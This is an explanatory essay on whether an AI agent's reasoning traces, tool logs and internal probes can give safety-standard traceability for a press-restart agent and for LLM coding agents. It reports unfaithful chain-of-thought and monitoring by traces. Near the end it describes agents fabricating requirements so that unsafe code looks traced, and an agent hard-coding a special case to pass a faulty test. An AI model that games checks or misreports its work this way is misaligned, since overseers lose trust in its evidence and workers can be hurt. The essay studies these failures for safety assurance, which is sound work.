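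The restart decision is an easy task that involves checking a button, an image and a short log. The factory could measure how much the agent needs its trace by running 1,000 test situations twice, once normally and once with an instruction to decide immediately. If the agent is right 990 times with a trace and 975 times without, it can nearly always decide correctly without writing lines 2 to 5. The engineers would then have little reason to assume that those lines determined the decision.

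Better models may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra could solve competition maths problems rated at 30.9 minutes half the time without a trace, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that the new figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's traces were shorter than its predecessor's, more often empty or nearly so, and less informative about what the model was doing. Longer traces were generally more informative, and most of the gap between the two models disappeared at greater lengths. The gap remained in two tests where a change in the model's surroundings shifted its answers, but the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of the change.

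Engineers can design the system so that its actions depend on the written reasoning. The agent could fill in a form with three fields (ready pressed, opening empty, no relevant fault), and ordinary code could start the ram only if all three were "yes". The form would then be a real cause of the restart, and an engineer could trace AG-1 to AG-3 into the code. Young describes a research method based on the same principle, in which the model translates a problem into symbols and a conventional program solves it. However, the agent would still decide what to write in the field for the camera image, so this design would reduce the learned part of the problem but not remove it.

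### One run or every run?

Even a perfectly faithful trace would describe only one restart, such as the one at 14:06 on Tuesday, but AG-2 applies to every restart. The source code of check_curtain also applies to every restart, so an engineer can read it once and draw a conclusion about future ones.

An assessor also has to approve the press before it enters service, when no traces from service exist. The developer could offer traces from tests instead. If the agent cited an empty opening in every one of 3,000 test runs, those traces would be useful, but they would support only a statistical claim about the tested situations, and the outcomes of the same runs would support that claim just as well.

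A gap in a reasoning trace is also harder to interpret than an empty cell in a trace matrix. If the trace has no line about faults, the fault log may have been empty, the agent may have read it and found nothing worth mentioning, or the agent may never have opened it.

### Would the trace be the same next time?

A language model's output can vary from run to run, so the same agent with the same inputs could write six lines today and "All conditions met" tomorrow. The answer can also change. In the replication with 30 models, when a model had got a question wrong, the researchers sampled its answer five times in total without a hint. The model was right at least once on about 41% of these questions.

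A change of wording would be harmless if the reasoning stayed the same, but someone would have to judge that for every new trace. An engineer links check_curtain to LL-31 once, and the link remains valid until someone changes either one.

A trace can also stay the same while the behaviour changes. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) studied an NVIDIA driving model that states an action, a target and a reason for each manoeuvre. They disturbed its camera images with effects such as glare, fog and blur. In 19,461 cases, the planned path moved by more than about 15 metres. At least one of the stated fields changed in only 48.4% of those cases, and in the rest the action, target and reason all stayed the same.

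Sometimes there may be nothing to compare. Suppliers often show users only a summary of the trace. When the UK institute tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. A factory that relied on them for evidence would have gaps in its records that it could not fill later.

### Who can check it?

The agent writes its own trace, so someone else has to review it. An independent engineer can use the log to check whether the operator pressed "ready" at 14:05, and the stored image to check whether the opening was empty. It is much harder to check whether those facts led to the restart.

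One way to check a trace is to change a fact and run the agent again. petermccannstrain's *The Model Cannot Mark Its Own Work* gives a hypothetical example of an agent that refuses a refund because the customer used a non-refundable promotional code. The trace cites the right rule and the decision is correct. But if the agent still refuses after someone swaps the code for a refundable one, it did not decide for the reason it gave. Engineers could test the press in the same way by putting a glove in the opening, leaving everything else unchanged and seeing whether the agent still restarts the ram.

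The test result is good evidence, and anyone can repeat the test. However, the trace is not the source of that evidence, since it only suggested what to test. The result also shows only that the image mattered in that situation.

No engineer can read thousands of traces, so a developer may want another language model to review them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate session. It flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed an illogical shortcut, but it also flagged 40 others. That may be acceptable for choosing which traces need a closer look, but the review is not independent in the sense of the standards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that when the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, their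 agreement may just reflect shared assumptions.

Human reviewers may also struggle to understand the text. The UK institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases.

### What kind of explanation do the standards need?

Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, derived 19 criteria for explanations from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AMLAS guidance. The criteria cover seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. One criterion is based on ISO/PAS 8800's description of how a triggering condition leads to an error that spreads through the system. It requires the explanation to contain a directed path from the input condition to the hazardous behaviour.

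They then scored six methods on whether the type of output each produces could meet a criterion, regardless of how well the method is implemented.

| Method | What it produces | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A diagram of causes and effects, with the size of each effect | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | The route from a cause to the output | 9 | 7 | 3 |
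| Counterfactuals | A changed input that would have changed the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranking of inputs by their contribution | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Language trace | A stated action, target and reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | A heat map over the image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

At each stage, the rubric gives a method two points for each criterion it satisfies and one for each it partly satisfies. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best method outside the causal group scores 3, a gap of 5/8, or about 62%. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also meet this threshold, each with a gap of 50%. For monitoring during operation, language traces tie with causal models at 4 points out of 6.

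The basic idea is convincing, since a ranked list can't contain a chain of causes, however much it is tuned. The scores are more debatable, because the paper that assigns them also devised the rubric, and it uses a strict reading of "causal" from statistics. The low score for language traces also reflects the driving model's short, fixed fields. An agent that writes freely could write "glare hid the signal, so I did not brake", which at least looks like a causal chain. The rubric does not measure faithfulness, which is whether that chain is what actually led to the agent's decision.

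The other methods can also produce well-formed explanations that are wrong. In the driving experiment, the fitted causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances to the change in path, or four under a looser statistical test, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed images detected an effect from all seven. Attempts to identify the root cause from later signals were right 30.4% of the time, while always naming the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time. In one case, extra brightness shifted the planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible influences, the causal model identified a symptom as the cause, and the language trace did not change.

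### Can engineers look inside the model instead?

Attribution methods such as SHAP have one clear advantage over prose, which is that engineers calculate the result and do not have to take the agent's word for it. The toy camera network shows how the calculation works. Its output rises by 0.80 between the empty, dark tool (*s* = 0, *b* = 0.3) and the bare hand (*s* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8), and this difference has to be divided between size, *s*, and brightness, *b*:

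| Order of changes | Due to *s* | Due to *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Change *s* first, then *b* | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Change *b* first, then *s* | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 |

By this measure, size counts three times as much as brightness, as an engineer would hope in a hand detector. But the same network misses the hand in a black glove, where only the brightness is different. The attribution is correct for the first image, but it doesn't show that the network will fail on the second.

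Other methods read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Scalena and colleagues used probes to detect how close a model was to settling on its answer, and the probes also worked on kinds of task they had not been trained on. On the press, such a probe might show that the agent had decided to restart before it wrote the line about the camera image.

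Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether their model would ignore a corrupted step, correct it or follow it. The probes were right about 75% of the time. An earlier figure of 99.9% depended on flawed labels, which is a warning for anyone presenting probe results to an assessor. Jia and Mu then tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing its activations in the directions the probes had found. Pushing in one direction had no effect in 11,556 attempts, but pushing in eight at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

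So the probes found information that correlates with the behaviour but mostly does not control it. A trace link has to identify what controls the behaviour. For example, if an engineer deletes the line in check_curtain that switches the valve off, the valve stays on. Nobody has shown a comparable connection between AG-2 and specific activations in a large model. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which a factory will not have if the supplier hosts the model, and engineers would have to revalidate the probes after every retraining.

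Interpretability does better than prose reasoning traces on independence and repeatability, since two engineers with the same frozen model and input can get the same reading. It has not yet produced traceability links that cover all runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that developers need ways to audit models beyond their chain of thought, which suggests that even suppliers do not consider existing methods sufficient.

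### Where traces are still useful

Traces are still useful where somebody will check what they suggest, because a false or incomplete trace then does limited damage. Hazard analysis is the clearest example. Line 4 of the invented trace contains the claim that low oil pressure does not affect the valve. Whether or not this thought influenced the agent, an engineer who reads it can ask the valve's manufacturer, learn that low pressure slows the valve, and write a derived requirement that the agent shall never restart the ram with that warning in the log. The new requirement gets its own test and its own row in the matrix, so the trace is no longer needed.

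Engineers can also use traces to decide which runs to review. Jones's habit of checking how a model has interpreted his question is sound for this purpose, because he knows what he meant and can spot a misreading. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. A factory could have a person examine every restart whose trace is empty or doesn't mention the camera image. It should avoid rewarding the agent in training for traces that pass the review, since the agent could learn to write acceptable traces without behaving any better. It would also have to review some ordinary-looking restarts, because the driving experiment suggests that many serious deviations leave the trace unchanged.

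After an accident, a trace can give investigators a first list of possible causes. If the ram came down on an operator's hand and line 3 described an empty opening, they would first check the image for a stale frame or a dark glove. They could then restore the same version of the model, feed it the recorded inputs and change them one at a time until the agent no longer restarted the ram. They can do this only if the factory has kept the raw trace, the exact model and everything the agent received from its tools.

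## What can tool logs and operating records prove?

A reasoning trace is the agent's own account of a restart. The software that connects the agent to the press can keep a separate record, called a tool log. Whenever the agent fetches an image, reads the fault log or starts the ram, its request passes through this software, which can store the request and the reply.

If the agent writes that the image from 14:06 shows an empty opening, but the tool log contains no request for an image, the agent never looked at one. When a trace doesn't mention faults, an engineer can also use the tool log to check whether the agent opened the fault log and what was in it.

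Operating records are less helpful for showing what the agent did with the information. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Watson* that these records show where and when an agent failed but reveal little about why. Their system tries to reconstruct the reason afterwards. A second agent with the same model and settings receives the original input and output and writes reasoning that could connect them. The system then discards any reasoning that neglects the parts of the input that most influenced the output. The remaining explanation is plausible, but like any other reasoning trace, it could misrepresent how the agent produced the output.

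### One entry for one restart

For the restart at 14:06 on Tuesday, the software might write this entry:

| Field | Recorded value | What the field links |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:06:12.418 | The restart to the events before it |
| Model and prompt | Fingerprint of the weights file; prompt version 12 | The restart to the version that the engineers tested |
| Input | "Ready" pressed at 14:05:40; image 88,412 taken at 14:06:09; one fault, low oil pressure | The decision to the facts the agent received |
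| Call | Start ram, press 3 | The decision to the action |
| Result | Controller accepted the command; ram moving at 14:06:12.530 | The action to its effect on the machine |
| Requirement checked | AG-1: pass. AG-2: image is later than "ready", content not checked. AG-3: fail | The restart to the requirements |

The last field is the closest to a conventional trace link, and its value depends on who fills it in. If the agent does, it is just another self-report. Here, ordinary code compares the entry with each requirement. The agent had reasoned that low oil pressure was harmless, but the engineers had put it on their list of faults that can delay the valve, so the code recorded a failure of AG-3. For AG-2, the code can compare two times, but someone still has to look at the image. (The same code could run before the ram starts and block the restart, but it would then be a run-time monitor.)

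Published designs record similar things. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links a tool call to the session, the agent's plan, the permission it used and the version of the policy that allowed the call. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner use eight fields, including one for any human approval. They record the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, which on the press would reveal if software in between had changed the ram's speed. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and versions and partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

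### When can an assessor trust the log?

The log first has to be complete. Numbering the entries makes a deleted one easy to notice, but a call that bypasses the recorder never gets a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives all of them. The factory could configure the press controller to accept start commands only through the recorder, and compare the log with the controller's own counter. If the controller counted 3,004 starts by the agent and the log contains 3,001, three are missing from the log.

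Nobody should be able to alter the log unnoticed. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different hash. If someone edits entry 57 to remove the low oil pressure, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so somebody else must hold a recent one.

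Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a 32-byte hash for each batch of entries on a public blockchain. In their tests, the system detected every edited, deleted, reordered or forked record with no false alarms, and it added about 48 microseconds per event. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a factory could probably get most of the benefit by sending its assessor one hash a day. None of these methods protects against an attacker who takes over the computer that writes the log, because any false entries written from then on will have matching hashes.

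The agent itself could also tamper with the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agent systems cannot alter. The press agent should therefore have no password or tool that gives it access to the recorder. *Authorization Architectures* also warns that a complete log is an attractive target for attackers, since it may contain personal data. The press's log would include thousands of pictures of people at work.

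The clocks matter because AG-2 requires an image taken after the operator pressed "ready". If the camera's clock is ten seconds fast, an image taken five seconds before the press will appear in the log as taken five seconds after it, and the check will pass. The model's version matters as well. A factory that runs its own model can record a hash of the weights, but if a supplier hosts the model, the factory can record only the name the supplier gives it, and the supplier might change the model without changing the name.

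### Can engineers run the decision again?

With a good log, engineers can replay a decision by giving the same model the same inputs. If the model makes the same decision, that partly confirms that the log is accurate. Engineers also need this baseline before they change the inputs one at a time, as in an accident investigation.

Replaying a logged run can fail to reproduce the original output even if investigators switch off the model's random choice of words. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. It rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 1000.8 to 1001. In a language model, a difference like this can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and all the text after that word may then change.

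In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company rewrote the relevant calculations and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of one model, with an overhead of about 61.5%. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the server's scheduling and caching can also change the results, so fixing the arithmetic alone is not enough to guarantee identical outputs.

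The slowdown from making output reproducible has since shrunk a lot. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) found that people still used deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. It measured a 56% drop in a server's throughput when a single request needed a reproducible answer. *CoRun* (2026) controlled the shape of each batch instead of rewriting the calculations, and improved throughput by 15% to 324% over the earlier approach. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported reproducible output on two models at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per word fragment, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the servers' built-in deterministic modes.

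So exact replay is now practical for a factory that runs its own model. If a press agent makes only one decision an hour, the factory could even process each request alone, which would remove the effect of other users' requests. The factory has to choose a reproducible setup before the press enters service, because engineers cannot make past decisions reproducible afterwards. They also need to record the server software, its settings and the type of chip. Exact replay is harder with a hosted model, because only the supplier controls the software, settings and chips.

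Reproducibility also does not show whether a decision is right. A perfectly reproducible agent that misreads a certain fault message will misread it every time.

### What the rules ask manufacturers to record

In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA asks for records that serve three purposes: the operator's monitoring of safe use, the manufacturer's continuing safety assessment, and accident investigation. Under objective EXP-09, the records must be enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and identify unexpected behaviour. Objective EXP-08 adds the results of monitoring for inputs outside the ODD, poor performance and low confidence. Recording must start no later than the system does and continue while it operates. EASA notes that a separate recorder is often preferable, and it expects crashworthy memory on aircraft. EASA's examples include comparing inputs in service with the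 original assumptions about the ODD, which on the press could reveal that a factory had switched all its workers to black gloves.

Article 12 of the AI Act, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires automatic records of events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and of events needed to monitor the system after sale and in use. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on EUR-Lex, sets two start dates for this requirement. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, and the earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

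The same regulation removed machinery from the AI Act's direct regime, so Article 12 will not apply directly to the press. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover AI that is a safety component, and the recitals exclude systems intended solely for automation or convenience. The camera network clearly has a safety function. The restart agent's maker might argue that the agent only automates a chore, even though a wrong restart could crush someone's hand.

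The Machinery Regulation has its own recording rules, which apply from 20 January 2027 according to IBF Solutions. The text on EUR-Lex requires control systems to log interventions and each version of the safety software uploaded after sale, and to keep this log available for five years after the upload. For machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", manufacturers must also enable recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year. Both records are solely for showing compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It is unclear whether a frozen model counts as "self-evolving", since it learned its behaviour but no longer changes.

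ISO/IEC 24970, the planned international standard on AI logging, has more technical detail. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft of the standard, has developers choose which events to log according to risk. They must document their criteria, the accuracy of any timestamps and what happens when the log's memory is full. The draft also requires traceability between events and log entries where this is feasible and necessary to manage risk. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, while its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. VDE, the German technology association, reports that the European standard is the one intended for harmonisation under the AI Act.

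These rules would give investigators much of the entry for Tuesday's restart, but probably not the last row. EASA's recording objectives, Article 12 and the Machinery Regulation do not require recording the number of the requirement that an event satisfied or broke. The draft's list of possible log-entry components has no field for it either, though a developer could include it in the entry's data.

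### What does a clean record prove?

If the probability of an error is *p* and restarts are independent, the chance that the agent restarts the press *n* times without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* error-free restarts, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*. The same calculation works for hours of operation, with an error rate per hour in place of *p*.

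The next table assumes that the press runs 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, and that the agent restarts it once an hour.

| Clean restarts (or hours) | 95% upper bound | Time on one press |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 working days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 5,000 years |

The last row is relevant because IEC 61508 requires fewer than 10^−7 dangerous failures per hour at SIL 3 for a safety function in frequent use. A thousand presses could collect 30 million hours in five years, but those hours would be enough to show that the requirement is met only if they were free of errors. A single error makes this harder to show. For example, one error in 3,000 restarts raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

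A clean log also means only that nobody recorded an error. If the agent restarts the ram while an operator's black-gloved hand is in the opening, and the operator pulls the hand out in time, the log may look normal. Someone has to review the stored images to find such cases. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the bound doubles.

Most restarts are also easy. Suppose that in 2,970 of the 3,000 cases, the opening was empty and there was no fault. An agent that always restarted the ram would have got all of those right. Only the other 30 cases tested whether the agent would wait, and 30 correct decisions support an upper bound of about one in ten on its error rate in such cases. As with the black gloves in the camera test, the overall bound holds only for the same mix of cases, and a factory with an older valve could have far more faults.

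Restarts may not be independent either. If the agent's decision depends entirely on the wording of the fault message, and the log contains only 12 different messages, then 3,000 restarts amount to roughly 12 trials. The bound would then be about 22%.

### A model update restarts the count

The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. If the supplier updates the model every month, each version performs only about 500 restarts on one press, and the bound never gets below about 1 in 170. To collect 30 million hours between monthly updates, the supplier would need 60,000 presses. A new prompt or a reworded fault message raises the same problem. Engineers may be able to argue that such a small change cannot matter, but they would have difficulty arguing this about new weights.

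The old log is still useful as a set of tests. Engineers can give the new version the recorded inputs and see whether it makes the same decisions. This works only until the new version makes a different request. If it requests a second image before restarting, the log has none to supply, because the old version never requested one. As with test images, restarts that the engineers have used to adjust the prompt are no longer an independent test.

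Even with a frozen model and a complete log, the engineers can establish only how often the agent has met AG-2. The log can show that it did so on 3,000 restarts, but unlike the code of check_curtain, it doesn't show why the next restart would go the same way. If a note about a late order appears in the agent's fault log for the first time tomorrow, the engineers can't tell from those 3,000 entries whether the agent will still wait for an empty opening.

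## What changes if the agent writes the software instead of running it?

If the factory keeps the light curtain and has a language-model agent write check_curtain, the agent plays no part once the press is running, so a note about a late order can't affect the ram. The engineers can review check_curtain like any other function, measure its structural coverage and fill in every row of the trace matrix.

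Developers still have to decide how far to trust the agent. They can check everything it produces, as they would with code from an unknown contractor. If they use its output unchecked, the agent itself has to go through tool qualification.

### The rules for tools

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The aim, which LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes from the standard, is confidence at least equivalent to that of the process the tool takes over. DO-330, the companion standard for tools, has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, the level depends on the level of the software and on which of three criteria the tool meets. Rapita Systems combines the two in a table much like this one:

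| What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's output becomes part of the software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| The tool could miss an error, and the developer also uses its results to cut back some other process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| The tool could miss an error in the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

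A coding agent whose output nobody checks falls in the top row. AdaCore notes that DO-330 resembles DO-178C because it was based on the DO-178 text. At TQL-1, the developer would therefore need requirements, a design and trace links for the agent itself, and would again have to find the requirement behind a weight.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a tool's impact as TI1 if a fault in the tool could neither introduce an error into the product nor hide one, and as TI2 otherwise. They then rate their confidence that they would prevent or catch the tool's errors, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low or unknown). The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool rated TI1 or TD1 is TCL1 and needs no qualification. TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3, which needs the most evidence.

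IEC 61508 classifies tools by what they produce. T1 tools, such as text editors, generate nothing that contributes to the executable program. T2 tools, such as test harnesses, can miss an error but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, generate output that ends up in the program.

| Standard | Coding agent, output fully checked | Coding agent, output unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | No qualification | TQL-1 at Level A, down to TQL-4 at Level D |
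| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: qualification |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with the checks offered as protection against the tool's errors | T3, with evidence that the tool conforms to its specification |

A language model seems unable to meet the requirements in the right-hand column at the higher integrity levels. For TCL3 at ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard. It only recommends relying on a record of past use, and a supplier that updates the model every month would keep resetting that record. IEC 61508 calls for evidence that a T3 tool does what its specification or documentation describes, and nobody has written such a specification for a general-purpose model. Without that evidence, the developer must have effective measures against failures that the tool could cause. Fully checking the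 code is a plausible measure, but the assessor would have to agree.

Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, reaches the same conclusion about aviation, calling DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". He advises tracking every artifact that a model generates and whether a person has reviewed it. His company sells software for such tracking, but the advice follows from the rules.

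EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI tools in a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It said tools might not need qualification if their users fully and independently verify the output. An organisation that relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper isn't a rule, and it covers AI tools in approved organisations generally, not just coding agents. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 20 115D*, the circular that accepts DO-178C, refers developers of new software to the standard's ordinary section on tools and has no separate route for AI.

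### How much checking is enough?

A developer can use a coding agent today without qualifying it, provided people do all the verification the standard requires. The difficulty is the amount of work. If an agent writes 3,000 lines overnight and a careful reviewer gets through 150 lines an hour, the review takes 20 hours, and the agent can write another 3,000 lines the next night.

A second agent could do the checking, which would make it a verification tool under DO-178C. If it compares check_curtain with LL-31 and nobody repeats the comparison, it needs TQL-5. If the developer also uses its approval to justify skipping some other check, it needs TQL-4 at Levels A and B. TQL-5 is much easier to reach than TQL-1, because the developer tests the tool against requirements for its intended use and does not have to show how it was built. A frozen model with one narrow task might qualify at that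 level.

Generated tests need checking too. Seres gives an example in which a model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test runs the function, then gets the expected answer by running the same function again. The two results always agree, so the test cannot fail, but it would still raise the coverage figure.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared tests that a model derived from the specification with tests from a model told only to look for unusual cases. In one set of 54 generated programs, 42 had bugs at first, and each kind of tester caught 40 of them. Specification-based tests led to better repairs, because a tester without the specification could trigger a bug but often could not supply the correct answer. With GPT-5.3-codex, 100% of programs were correct after repair when the tests came from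 the specification, compared with 72% otherwise. The tasks were small, such as counting the days in a month, but the result fits DO-178C's rule that tests must come from requirements.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) warns of both over-reliance on language models and unwarranted rejection of them. It classifies uses by the model's autonomy, the impact of an error and how easily people can observe the model's output. By those measures, an agent is much better suited to writing a ten-line function than a 500-page safety analysis.

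### Generated code, links and safety cases

Safety engineers have mostly studied models as assistants. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) gave six models four safety-related programming tasks and compiled a catalogue of typical faults for reviewers. The models included GPT-4 and CodeLlama, so the ranking is out of date, but the catalogue is still useful.

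A larger example is a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that a language model generated. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that it handled correct programs well but was very poor at detecting errors in incorrect ones. He attributes this to the training data, since most published C code is free of such errors. He also found that at least one optimisation had no effect in his tests, although the compiler contained code meant to perform it. A link from the requirement for that optimisation to this code would still look complete in a trace matrix.

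There are more proposals than measurements for trace links themselves. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) propose, but have not tested, a design in which a language model reads the project's documents and drafts links. To limit invented links, a database holds the permitted chain from requirement to implementation, verification, evidence and the relevant clause of the standard.

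A test would have to measure both missing links and wrong links. Suppose a project has 2,000 correct links, and a model proposes 1,900, of which 1,800 are right. Its precision is about 95% and its recall is 90%. The 100 wrong links are more dangerous than the 200 missing ones, because many of the missing links will leave empty cells that an engineer will investigate, while the wrong links fill cells that should be empty. If a wrong link connects SYS-5 to a function unrelated to restarts, engineers may not notice that the protection against restarts is missing.

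Models can also draft safety cases. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang first wrote one by hand for the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move. This produced 16 artifacts, including safety requirements and a hazard analysis. They then had a language model recreate the safety case from these artifacts. They recommend combining human expertise with the model. The test was easier than real work because people had already done the hazard analysis.

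Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared hazard analyses and safety requirements from models with those of experienced engineers, and concluded that the models could support the engineers but not replace them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review existing safety cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to be useful. Newer models would probably do better on all of these tasks, but that would not settle who should approve their drafts.

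### Links written to fit the code

A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any piece of code, and this threatens the main use of backward traceability. Engineers caught the dust filter, for example, because it had no requirement above it. Suppose instead that an agent adds the filter and the engineers ask it to complete the trace matrix. It writes a new requirement, LL-32: "The controller shall confirm a broken beam with three successive readings." It then links LL-32 up to SW-12 and down to the filter, and adds a test that the filter passes, so the filter is no longer an orphan even though the press is just as dangerous.

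People do this too, usually the week before an audit. An agent does it faster and in better prose.

Evidence derived from the code can fit the code well, as an experiment with formal specifications shows. A formal specification states in mathematical notation what a program must do, so that software can try to prove that the program does it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), three models wrote specifications for 500 correct programs. The proofs succeeded most often when the models saw only the code and not the requirement, in 341 of 1,500 attempts (22.7%). One requirement defined each size of a shape in terms of the previous size. A model that read this requirement wrote a specification in the same form, which was arguably more faithful but too hard for the automatic prover. The specification written from the code alone mirrored the code,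 and the prover accepted it at once.

All 500 programs were correct, so copying the code did no harm. With the dust filter, a specification that mirrored the code would include the three readings, and the proof would succeed.

The engineers can guard against this by approving the requirements before the agent writes any code, and by not letting the agent add or change them. If the agent needs a new requirement, it has to submit one for safety review as a derived requirement. The engineers could also adapt the method of *LM2Alloy* (2026), which generated one specification from a project's documentation and another from its code, in separate sessions with GPT-4o. Differences between the two suggest that the code has drifted from what people wanted. For the press, the specification from the documents would set a limit of 30 ms, and the one from the code 40 ms.

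### Are two agents independent?

Separate sessions of the same model are a weak form of independence. DO-178C requires someone other than the author to carry out certain checks because a second person may notice what the author missed. If the same model writes check_curtain, T-31 and the review, it can misread LL-31 the same way in all three, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 configurations. Forty-eight produced a program that passed 200 initial tests, and the researchers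 ran those programs on a million random inputs.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A second agent that made the same mistake while writing the tests would have approved the wrong answer.

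Running three programs and taking a majority vote still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, so voting mainly protected against that program. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, since a group still fails if two of its three programs make it.

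### Can agents teach each other to cheat?

Agents that work together can also influence each other. Suppose test T-31 wrongly requires the valve to stay on for one combination of inputs in which a beam is broken and the ram is closing. A correct version of check_curtain fails this test. An honest agent reports the error, while a cheating agent passes the test by adding a special case that keeps the valve on for that combination.

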